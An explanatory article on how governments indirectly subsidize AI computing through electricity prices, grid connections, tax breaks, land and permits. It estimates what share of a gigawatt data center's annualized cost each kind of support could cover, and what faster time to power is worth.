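# Indirect state subsidy of AI computing through energy, land, permits and tax

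## What the support is and when it counts as a subsidy

Indirect state subsidy of AI computing is government support that lowers the cost of running AI data centers without paying for the computing itself. A data center is a building or campus full of computers. The largest AI sites hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and use as much electricity as a city. Governments in the United States, China and the Gulf states provide this support through electricity prices, spending on the power grid, taxes, land and permits.

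Some of this support is a subsidy in the ordinary sense, where the public pays so that a company doesn't have to. Some of it costs the public nothing, because the government only stops delaying a project. And some of what looks like support is just cheap local hydropower. To judge whether governments are making AI models bigger than they would otherwise be, we first have to separate these cases and know what companies gain from the electricity they use.

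### What a training run needs

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run is the single long computation that sets those parameters from data. OpenAI's chief scientist describes the core of it as training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer explains that a later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as a useful assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

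Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses, measured in arithmetic operations. The word can also mean the chips that do the calculation. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts recent runs by the leading companies at around 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Builders measure the electricity in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) and gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). The research group Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site draws as much power as about a million American homes.

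A rough calculation converts a run's operations into the megawatts it needs. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. A run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 8,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and 43 MW. A run five times as large would take about 145,000 chips and 217 MW over the same 100 days.

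Newer chips do more work per watt, but companies have added compute faster than chips have become more efficient. In a forecast written with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, Epoch AI found that the power demand of the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and passed 100 MW, and projected that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. Companies can't avoid this growth in demand by running the same chips for longer, because the field moves too fast. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money. Bigger runs therefore need more chips at once. The chips can be spread across sites, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, but companies are still planning single sites of several gigawatts.

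The final run is also only part of what a site does. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), it used less than a quarter of research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. The final run's share may be shrinking. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. Kaplan added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Cheaper computing could therefore lead to more experiments without changing the size of the final run much.

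### Where a run stops

Language models trained with more compute predict text better, but the gains get steadily smaller. The usual measure is loss, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the overall loss is the average across all the words. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls with compute along a power law. Each doubling of compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining loss, so the reduction shrinks each time, while each doubling costs twice as much as the one before.

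In an invented example, a company can train a model for $100 million. Each doubling of compute cuts the model's loss by a tenth, and the company expects to earn $30 million for every point of loss it removes.

| Cost of the run | Loss (first run = 100) | Extra cost of this doubling | Worth of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100 | | |
| $200 million | 90 | $100 million | $300 million |
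| $400 million | 81 | $200 million | $270 million |
| $800 million | 72.9 | $400 million | $243 million |

Only the first two doublings are worth their cost. The stopping point, the size of run beyond which one more unit of compute costs more than the improvement it buys is worth, is a little under $400 million. If government support made all compute 10% cheaper, the third doubling would cost $360 million and still lose money. The company would enlarge its run somewhat, but the discount would have to reach about 39% before the whole third doubling paid for itself.

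*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not contradict the shrinking steps, because the figures track loss by date, and methods and data changed along with the amount of compute. Better methods lower the whole curve of loss against compute without making it straight. Raschka takes the same figures as evidence that this kind of training has not hit a plateau, but would still like to see them plotted against compute.

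The $30 million is a weaker point in the example, because customers don't pay for lower loss itself. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss before reinforcement learning, yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on an index that combines many capability tests. A company choosing the size of a run has to guess what the finished model will earn, and outsiders don't see that guess.

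There is also a cruder reason to stop. A company may want a larger run and be unable to get the power for it.

### The grid and the wait to join it

The grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity from generators to users. In much of the United States, an operator calls on the cheapest plants first, then more expensive ones until supply meets demand, and every plant used earns the price of the last one needed. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes this market and explains that customers pay for the lines outside it, at rates that regulators approve.

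Interconnection covers the studies, agreements and construction needed to join a large user or power plant to the grid. Engineers simulate the network at its busiest hour with the new user or plant attached and look for equipment that would overload. They estimate the cost of the upgrades, and if the applicant decides to go ahead, the utility builds them. If an applicant further up the queue drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the study for those behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have filed since 2000.

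The median wait for an American power plant to connect to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Large users have a separate but similar queue. In October 2025 developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. Many such requests are speculative, but the grid operator still has to deal with them. Waits run up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

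### What the state gives up

If a government gives up anything through the *electricity price*, it gives up money. It can order a low tariff, have a state-owned utility grant one, or pay part of the bill. The shortfall may come out of the treasury, the utility's profits or other customers' bills, so the lack of a line in the public budget is weak evidence that there is no subsidy.

*Grid spending* is harder to classify, because the public often contributes by taking on risk. Say a utility builds a $500 million line for one data center and plans to recover the money over 30 years. If the company stays and pays, nobody else loses money. But if there is a 10% chance that it leaves early with the whole sum unpaid, the public has taken on an expected loss of $50 million, even if the company ends up paying in full. Cost shifting is when other electricity customers end up paying for plant or lines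 built to serve data centers. Ostrovsky points out that a large new buyer can also lower everyone's rates where the existing network has room, because the utility can spread its costs over more sales.

With a *tax* break, the government gives up revenue that its ordinary rules would have brought in. Whether the company would have built there and paid the tax without the break is a separate and difficult question. With a *land* lease, the government gives up the difference between the market rent and the rent it charges. An agency that charges the full market rent gives up no money, but the company may still gain a site next to a power line and a single landlord instead of dozens.

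Speeding up *permits* removes only delay if the shortened review was doing no good, but some reviews do a lot of good. In Memphis, Ostrovsky writes, Elon Musk's company xAI hastily assembled gas turbines for a data center, reportedly without pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods. If officials issue a permit faster by skipping the check for that kind of harm, the neighbors bear the consequences.

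### Tests for a subsidy

Energy economists start from the price. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, compares what users pay with a reference price that reflects the full cost of supply. The IEA's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* gives the formula:

Subsidy = (reference price − price paid) × units consumed

For a data center, the benchmark is the price the site would pay without special treatment. Choosing it is the hard part of the calculation. For oil, gas and coal, the IEA uses the price at the nearest international hub, adjusted for transport. Countries trade too little electricity for that method to work, so for electricity the IEA uses each country's average cost of producing and delivering power, excluding the cost of building new capacity.

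That omission hardly matters when the new customer is a household, but it does when the new customer needs a gigawatt. Suppose a full grid serves a steady 10 GW at an average cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a new 1 GW data center requires a new plant whose power costs 9 cents. The utility charges everyone the new average, about 6.3 cents. The data center has no special tariff, so a benchmark of average cost shows no gap. Yet it pays 2.7 cents less than its power costs, and the older customers make up the difference by paying 0.27 cents more per kilowatt-hour. On a full grid, the cost of new supply is therefore the better benchmark. A utility could fairly reply that it has averaged costs this way for every new factory and suburb, but those seldom add a gigawatt at a time. CSIS judged that the United States has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of demand needs a new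 gigawatt of dependable supply.

The price gap also misses support that never shows up in a price. For taxes, the usual test is revenue forgone, which is what the company would owe under the normal rules minus what it does owe. The difficulty is deciding which rules count as normal. A state favors data centers if it taxes everyone's equipment except servers, but not if it taxes no one's equipment. People disagree about the cases in between, where an exemption covers data centers along with many other businesses.

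The closest thing to a legal standard is the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, which sets out when one country may act against another's subsidies. American trade law uses the same core definition, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. The agreement's rules apply only to measures that meet three conditions.

1. There is a financial contribution. Grants and loans count, and so does revenue "otherwise due" that a government does not collect. Goods and services count too, except for "general infrastructure", so a substation for one campus probably qualifies and a regional power line for all comers probably does not. A government can't avoid the rule by directing a private utility to do the giving.
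2. The contribution confers a benefit. When a government supplies goods such as power, the benefit exists only if it charges less than adequate remuneration, judged by market conditions in the country where it supplies them.
3. The subsidy is specific to certain enterprises or industries. A generally applicable tax rate is not specific. Nor is a program with objective criteria and automatic eligibility, unless a limited number of firms turn out to be the main users.

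The WTO agreement covers trade in goods, and computing sold over a network is mostly a service, so the agreement's definition of a subsidy is more useful here than its remedies. The Australian Treasury's *Definition of a fossil fuel subsidy* (2019) records a much wider IEA definition, which covers any government action, mainly concerning the energy sector, that lowers the price energy consumers pay, and includes regulation among its examples. A quicker grid connection might well be a subsidy under wording like the IEA's, but it is hard to see how it could be one under the WTO's, since no money, goods or revenue changes hands.

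### The same five cents

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs $438 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The bill alone doesn't show whether that price includes a subsidy.

Suppose the power comes from old hydroelectric dams and costs 4 cents a unit to make and deliver, including a fair return on the money invested in the dams and lines. If the utility earns a cent on every unit and would sell to any large customer on the same terms, there is no subsidy, and the company has found a good location.

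Now suppose the full cost is 7 cents and the treasury pays the missing 2. The price gap is 2 cents on 8.76 billion units, or $175 million a year, and this spending appears in the public accounts. If the regulator instead lets the utility add the 2 cents to the bills of households and shops, the subsidy is the same size but does not appear in those accounts.

Cheap power is hard to classify in a country that exports gas. Suppose power costs 4 cents to produce with gas at the domestic price and 7 cents with gas at the export price, and the utility charges 5 cents. The utility covers its costs, but the IEA would record a subsidy of 2 cents because the country could have earned that much more by charging world prices. Under the WTO test, which refers to conditions in the country of supply, the same tariff may confer no benefit.

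If the gas has no pipeline or terminal to leave by, it can't be sold at the export price, so the WTO answer is closer to the truth. The IEA's answer is closer when ships are ready to take the gas abroad. An estimate for such a country should give both figures.

### Delay

Waiting for a grid connection costs a company money even when nobody charges for the delay. If a company has put $5 billion into a finished site that has no connection, and its investors require a 10% annual return, each month of waiting costs about $42 million, not counting the value its chips lose as newer ones arrive. CSIS found that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price, and gives xAI as the example. xAI's Memphis site could at first draw only 8 MW from the grid, according to Works in Progress, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. CSIS notes that rented generators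 of this sort cost far more per unit of electricity than a large plant on the grid.

If officials remove a month of waiting that served no purpose, the company saves the $42 million it would have cost, and nobody else pays. Since this involves no transfer, it is not strictly a subsidy. The saving still belongs in an estimate of government support, because companies decide how much compute to buy based on total cost, and a dollar saved on waiting lowers that as much as a dollar saved on tax. But it should be listed separately, because taxpayers would recover nothing by ending it.

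Moving a data center to the front of a queue shortens its wait and lengthens that of other applicants. Several American grid operators have proposed faster processing for the projects they consider most viable or most needed, and part of the benefit to those projects comes from delaying the applicants they overtake.

### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to treat all cheap power as a subsidy. This makes governments in places with rivers, sun or nearby gas look more generous than they are, and it makes subsidy totals jump when no policy has changed. The IEA's worldwide figure for fossil fuel subsidies doubled in 2022 to more than $1 trillion, largely because international prices, which it uses as the benchmark, rose well above what many consumers were paying.

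The other mistake is to quote a headline sum as if it were a share of cost. Headline sums are themselves unreliable. In *Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a World Bank working paper, Kojima and Koplow (2015) set out to explain why published totals for the same subsidies ranged from half a trillion to two trillion dollars. Even a correct sum must be divided by the right cost to show how much the support matters to a site. For example, a tax package worth $2 billion over 20 years is worth $100 million a year. That is 1% of the annualized cost of a $10 billion-a-year site, counting its yearly running costs and a yearly share of its spending on buildings and equipment. If a smaller site costing $1 billion a year received the same $2 billion over ten years, the package would be worth $200 million a year, or 20% of its cost.

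## Breaking down what a gigawatt of AI computing costs

To work out what share of a site's cost a government has covered, we need the annualized cost of the whole site, split into the parts a government could make cheaper and the parts it couldn't. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a model by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier that provides most of this breakdown for a typical American data center with 1 GW of computing equipment. It estimates the annualized cost at about $8.5 billion. In the model, a large cloud company owns and runs the hypothetical site, buys all its power from the grid and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 racks, cabinets that hold 72 AI chips each. For scale, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A year of spending at that rate would cover the annualized cost of four or five such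 sites.

Epoch AI adapted the model from *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, which compares 100 MW sites in the UAE and the United States. Epoch AI scaled the American site up tenfold, replaced its H100 servers with GB200 racks and updated some of the prices. The annualized cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million, a large enough change between versions that the total should be treated as approximate.

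### Turning a purchase price into a yearly cost

The company pays about $38 billion to build and equip the site, then about $0.9 billion a year to run it. To put the two on the same footing, Epoch AI multiplies what the company spends up front by a capital recovery factor. This is the fraction of a purchase price that a buyer has to earn each year to repay it with a return over the life of the equipment. If r is the yearly return and n is the life in years:

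Capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The same formula gives the fixed payment on a loan. Say a company buys a $100 machine that lasts two years, and its investors want 10% a year. The factor is 0.576, so the machine has to earn $57.62 a year. After one year the company owes its investors $110, pays them $57.62 and still owes $52.38. By the end of the second year that debt has grown to $57.62, which the second payment clears.

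Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. The return in both is the average cost of capital in the computer services industry, which blends the returns lenders and shareholders demand. The server lifetime comes from cloud companies' accounts and estimates for AI hardware, and the building lifetime comes from studies of how long data centers last. A 9% return with lifetimes of 5.5 years for servers and 14 years for buildings produces these factors, but so does an 11.5% return with lifetimes of 6 and 20 years.

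Either way, a dollar spent on servers costs the company almost twice as much each year as a dollar spent on buildings, because servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

### The yearly bill

Epoch AI puts servers at 60% of the annualized cost. The other capital costs follow from the totals. Subtracting running costs from the annual total of $8.5 billion leaves $7.6 billion for capital. The two factors produce that sum if about $24 billion of the $38 billion went to servers and networking and about $14 billion to everything else.

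| Component | Paid up front | Factor | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | 0.24 | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking | $3 billion | 0.24 | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Buildings, substations and outside cabling | $14 billion | 0.13 | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | | | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water | | | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | | $8.5 billion | 100% |

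Rounding in the inputs could move a few hundred million dollars a year between networking and buildings, but it hardly affects the figures for servers and electricity. The order also fits Epoch AI's ranking of servers first, then the facility, then networking.

Nearly 90% of the annualized cost is therefore capital, and most of that capital goes to equipment, which a state doesn't make cheaper by offering land or power. *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers* (2026), which uses a capital recovery factor to choose among American counties, also finds that capital is the biggest driver of cost. IT equipment sells for similar prices worldwide (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026), so moving to another country doesn't change the largest cost much.

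### The electricity line

Epoch AI's electricity cost is a product of five numbers:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour = $0.59 billion

The 0.71 means that the equipment uses an average of 71% of its maximum power over the year. Epoch AI took the figure from four estimates that the researcher Tyler Norris collected. It is reasonable for training too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual servers average 70 to 80% of their rated maximum during large training runs. At 80%, the bill would rise to $0.67 billion.

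The 1.14 is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power the site uses divided by the power its IT equipment uses. Cooling and electrical losses therefore add 14% to the power used by the IT equipment. PUE depends a lot on climate. Newkirk and colleagues explain that sites in cold places can cool themselves with outside air for much of the year, while those in hot and humid places need chillers that use a lot of power. Each extra 0.1 of PUE adds about $52 million a year at the American price, or 0.6% of the total, so a hot climate is a small disadvantage.

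The price, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, is an average of what industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, weighted by the number of data center projects there. Multiplying the other four numbers gives 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each one-cent change in the price changes the company's annualized cost by $71 million, or 0.8%.

Other estimates of the power bill can be more than twice Epoch AI's. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives an analyst's figure of $1.3 billion a year, which assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.8 times Epoch AI's, and a site that draws a full gigawatt every hour of the year. If Epoch AI's model used that bill, electricity would be about 14% of the annualized cost. Data centers in expensive markets may well pay 15 cents, but few run at full power all year.

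Estimates also differ in what they count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only the capacity of the IT equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, counts all the power a site draws and assumes a PUE of 1.2, so his gigawatt includes only 833 MW of IT equipment. His estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt becomes $49 billion on Epoch AI's basis.

A utility has to build for a site's peak demand rather than its average. Epoch AI finds that the total power capacity of large sites is typically about 1.3 times that of their IT equipment. A site with 1 GW of equipment would therefore need a connection of around 1.3 GW, though it draws only about 0.81 GW on average. If the utility charges only by the kilowatt-hour, it may not recover the cost of the unused capacity.

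### The most each kind of support could save

The table shows the most a company can gain from each channel, because a government can't discount a bill by more than 100% without paying the company directly.

Free electricity would save $0.59 billion a year, or 7%. A more realistic discount of a quarter would save less than 2%.

Free land would save much less than free electricity. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI counts only the return that the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere. A 1,000-acre campus at $250,000 an acre would tie up $250 million. At a 9% return, that costs the company about $23 million a year, or 0.3% of the total annual cost. Even if land were ten times as expensive, getting it free would save less than half as much as free electricity.

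A government or utility could also pay for the substations and other power equipment that the site needs. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this equipment costs $0.4 billion for a campus that draws 200 MW. Scaling that up to 1 GW of IT equipment and multiplying by the factor for buildings gives about $0.3 billion a year, or just under 4%.

The only taxes left in the model are property and payroll taxes. The model groups them with maintenance, staff, land and water in a single $0.3 billion line, so abolishing them would save less than 4%.

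Even a site with free power, free land, free power equipment and no further tax would therefore save the company less than $1.2 billion a year, or about 14% of the modeled cost. More expensive borrowing could offset part of that saving. At lifetimes of 5.5 and 14 years, raising the required return from 8% to 9% adds about $0.26 billion a year, almost half the value of free electricity.

These ceilings leave out the cost of waiting to open, because Epoch AI's model prices a site that is already running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that this cost matters more than energy prices or taxes.

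### Support already inside the $8.5 billion

Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment. It also lowers the property tax to reflect the reductions that large data centers have reported. The $8.5 billion is what a company pays after these breaks, so subtracting the value of a sales tax exemption from that figure would count the exemption twice.

The unsupported cost includes the tax that the exemption removes. If the normal rate is 6% and applies to the $24 billion of servers and networking, the tax would be $1.45 billion, which multiplied by the factor of 0.24 gives $0.35 billion a year. The unsupported cost is then about $8.85 billion, and the exemption is worth 4% of it. Property tax discounts also have to be added back, but their amount is harder to establish. Epoch AI calls its own estimate of them uncertain because many of the agreements are incomplete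 or hard to compare.

The electricity price can hide support in the same way, because the benchmark on a full grid is the cost of new supply. If new supply costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the unsupported bill is $0.85 billion a year. A site paying the ordinary 8.34 cents would then receive $0.26 billion a year in support, and the ceiling for the electricity channel would rise from 7% to about 10%.

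The model doesn't include tax on profits. A rule that lets companies deduct the cost of servers sooner may be valuable, but the $8.5 billion has no line to compare it with. Its value has to be calculated separately and converted to a yearly figure before it can be combined with the others.

### How far the assumptions move the shares

The most important assumption is how long the IT equipment lasts. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The electricity bill is the same in every case, so its share of the total nearly doubles between the three-year and seven-year cases. The last row below applies the 6% sales tax from the earlier example, with a 9% return.

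| | Three years | Main case | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized cost | $13 billion | $8.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Electricity as a share | 4.5% | 7% | 8.4% |
| Sales tax exemption as a share of unsupported cost | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The exemption's share stays the same because, without it, a company that replaces its servers more often would also pay the tax more often. In the three-year case, the exemption is worth nearly as much as free electricity, and most states already have one.

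Nobody knows yet which lifetime is right for the newest chips. A working chip can still be worth replacing if a newer one does several times as much with the same power, especially at a site that can't get more power. When companies choose a lifetime for their accounts, they are partly judging when this will happen, and they have some reason to choose a long one because spreading the cost over more years raises the profits they report now.

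More expensive equipment also reduces electricity's share of the total cost. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. With the same two factors and the same running costs, the total is $9.9 billion a year, of which electricity is 6%. With Van Nieuwerburgh's capital costs, the total is about $11 billion a year, of which electricity is a little over 5%.

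*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the cost of a single rack of 72 chips at about $4.5 million of capital, including a share of the data center, plus $190,000 a year to run it, of which $105,000 is electricity. If $3 million of the capital is the rack itself and the rest is longer-lived, Epoch AI's factors give an annualized cost of $1.1 million, of which electricity is nearly 10%. Treating all the capital as short-lived lowers the electricity share to about 8%.

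Electricity is a much larger share of the cost for a colocation landlord, who provides the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own equipment. Removing servers and networking from Epoch AI's model raises electricity from 7% of the cost to 22%. McKinsey compared the cost of colocation sites across countries and found that electricity prices and cooling needs explain the differences. An electricity discount can therefore matter a great deal to a landlord choosing between two countries but make little difference to what a company pays to train a model.

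### From a site to a training run

If a company used the whole site for one 100-day run, the run would account for $2.3 billion of the site's yearly cost, including $160 million for electricity. Electricity would still be 7% of the run's cost, because the run takes the same fraction of every yearly expense.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, provides a real example to check against. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour. Each chip draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. The rest of the computing equipment raises peak power by a factor of 2.03, and cooling and electrical losses raise it by a further factor of 1.2. Average power during training is about three quarters of the peak. Multiplying the H100-hours by these four figures gives about 315 gigawatt-hours (GWh, millions of kilowatt-hours), close to Epoch AI's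 published figure of 310.

Epoch AI then estimated the run's cost in two ways. Renting the chips at around $2 an hour gives $490 million. Adding the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of its electricity also gives $490 million. This agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because both methods use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public statements by xAI.

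For the electricity, Epoch AI used a range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- at 8 cents, 310 GWh costs $25 million, or 5% of $490 million;
- at 20 cents, it costs $62 million, or 13%.

An error in the number of chip-hours would hardly change these percentages, because it would change the electricity cost and the total cost by about the same proportion. Each H100-hour uses about 1.26 kilowatt-hours, which costs 10 to 25 cents out of a rental price of around $2, however long the run lasts. The percentages depend more on the allowance for other equipment. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 1.82 instead of 2.03, which would lower Grok 4's electricity use, and electricity's share of the cost, by about a tenth.

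At the 8.34 cents in the site model, electricity would have been about 5% of the cost of training Grok 4, so the 13% share results from the high price of power rather than unusually high consumption. A high price is plausible because Epoch AI concludes that the costly gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site supplied most of its electricity while Grok 4 was training. If xAI did pay 20 cents, getting the grid's 8.34 cents instead would have saved it about $36 million, or 7% of the cost of the run.

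## Pricing faster permits, grid connections and federal land in the United States

Before a data center can run, the company has to wait for permits, construction and power. Time to power is the number of months from a project's approval until its first chips are running. A government that shortens this time gives the company a benefit that doesn't appear on any bill, so its value has to be calculated.

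### Pricing a month of waiting

Time saved on a permit or any other step is worth something only if the site gets its first power sooner. Suppose a site needs a wetlands permit that takes 8 months and a grid connection that takes 30, and work on both starts on the same day. The company gets power no sooner if the agency issues the permit in 4 months, but it gains six months if the utility finishes the connection in 24, provided the buildings are ready.

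The simplest way to price those months is by the lost return on money already spent, as with the idle $5 billion site earlier. A tenth of Epoch AI's site, or 100 MW of equipment, has about $1.4 billion of buildings and power equipment and $2.4 billion of servers and networking. If the buildings are finished but the chips haven't arrived, a 9% return on $1.4 billion is about $10 million a month. If the chips have arrived, they go out of date while they sit idle, so the company also loses a twelfth of their yearly cost each month, which brings the total to about $59 million a month.

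Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so the lower figure fits most delays today. They expect the higher figure to apply more often as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. Neither figure includes the money the site would have earned.

### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that does include those earnings. It covers twelve years of operation for a hypothetical 100 MW data center in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. They assume a large cloud company pays for the site with its own cash and fills it with GB200 racks, as in Epoch AI's model.

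For each country, the model starts with an opening date and adds up income and costs year by year. Each chip is in use 70% of the time and rents for $10 an hour at first, with the rent falling as newer chips come out. The model subtracts the cost of construction, electricity, staff, tax and new chips every four years. At the end of year twelve, it adds a resale value of eight times the site's average yearly earnings. It discounts all future amounts, including the resale value, by 6% a year after inflation. The total is the site's life-cycle value, about $10 billion for the American site.

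Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time for the American site:

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value | Loss per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million | $59 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | $59 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million | $45 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million | $49 million |
| Electricity price up 50% | $221 million | |
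| Electricity price doubled | $441 million | |

The monthly cost of delay fluctuates because the model discounts by whole years. One more month of delay can push the chip purchase into the following year, which makes the delay look cheaper than it is. A reasonable estimate is $45 million to $59 million a month.

A year's delay therefore costs more than paying twice as much for electricity over the life of the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues round the cost of that delay to $550 million. The delay is also enough to drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries. In an interview for the paper, a Wall Street analyst said that a company with power for its chips will find customers whatever the power costs.

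The paper gives three reasons why delay is expensive. A 100 MW site could earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and a delay pushes that income back. Money already committed to the project earns nothing in the meantime. A company that develops its own models also gets them later, so it may lose customers and its research on the next models may slow.

Postponed income seems to account for nearly all of the $543 million. At a discount rate of 6%, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion today, a loss of $566 million, close to the model's result. The Carnegie figures don't include the value of having better AI models sooner, which could be the largest part of the total benefit for a company racing to train the next model.

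### How far to trust the $543 million

The result depends heavily on the rental price of computing. The $10 an hour is slightly below the lowest on-demand price in May 2026, $10.50. Large customers on multi-year contracts usually pay less than the on-demand price, although the biggest cloud companies can charge more than their smaller rivals. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If that relationship also holds for falling revenue, and a year's delay always costs the same fraction of the site's value, a revenue drop of about 11% would make doubling the electricity price as costly as the delay. A 30% drop would cut the cost of the delay to about $265 million. The claim that time matters more than power prices therefore applies to a boom, and would weaken quickly if computing became cheap to rent.

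The timelines are also rough. The American estimate of 24 months to first power is the average of 18 months for sites that start on gas turbines and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 large sites in Epoch AI's database, where the averages were 13 and 25 months. They raised both figures because queues are getting longer and because the database may overrepresent unusually large and fast projects. Epoch AI often infers opening dates from satellite images, and by default it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. A policy that saved two or three months would be hard to detect in these data.

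The estimate also usually counts time only from when a company announces a project or breaks ground, by which time the developer normally has a permit. It therefore leaves out the months spent finding land and getting early approvals. The model can be used to price a month lost to permitting, but not to estimate how many months permitting takes. An industry operator told the researchers that developers usually seek permits at several sites at once, often through other firms that sell them approved sites, and that getting energy is a greater bottleneck than permitting.

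The results are losses of value, and the site's value in the model is much larger than its cost, so a 5.5% loss of value can't be added to a tax break measured as a share of cost. It can be converted using the effect of electricity prices. Doubling the electricity price reduces the value by $441 million in the Carnegie model and adds 7% to the annualized cost in Epoch AI's. A year's delay reduces the value by 1.23 times as much, so it is equivalent to a permanent rise of about 8.5% in cost. This is approximate because the two models don't assume exactly the same power bill.

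Valuing a delay by the return lost on idle capital gives a much lower figure. If the buildings are finished but no chips are on site, a year's delay costs a 1 GW site about $1.3 billion once. Multiplied by the capital recovery factor for buildings, that is $0.16 billion a year, or 2% of the annualized cost. Saving a year is therefore worth between 2% and 8.5% of the annualized cost, and saving three months between 0.5% and 3%. The top of each range applies to a company that could rent out every chip at 2026 prices, and the bottom to one that would only avoid losing the return on an empty building.

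### Paying to skip the queue

A company can shorten the wait itself with on-site power, which it generates at the data center. Most companies that do this use gas turbines or engines until the grid connection is ready, then switch to the grid. On the Carnegie timelines, this cuts the time to first power from 30 months to 18.

The paper's sensitivity tests also show roughly what that year costs. In the on-site scenario, doubling the cost of turbines lowers the site's value by $168 million, and doubling the price of gas lowers it by another $20 million. The turbines and fuel must therefore cost roughly $190 million for 100 MW. Maintenance, batteries and spare turbines would add to that, but $190 million is well below the $543 million that the year is worth.

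The option of installing turbines limits how much a government can give a company by speeding up its grid connection. If a utility connects a site a year early, a company that would otherwise have installed turbines saves only the cost of the turbines and gas. That saving is 3% of the annualized cost, about a third of what gaining a year of operation would be worth.

The limit holds only while companies can get turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028, and buyers of large turbines wait two to three years or more. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but their supply is also tightening. Fuel cells take only three to four months but cost significantly more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that on-site power works well for hundreds of megawatts but would struggle to supply several gigawatts. The largest training sites are therefore most likely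 to gain the full value of a faster grid connection.

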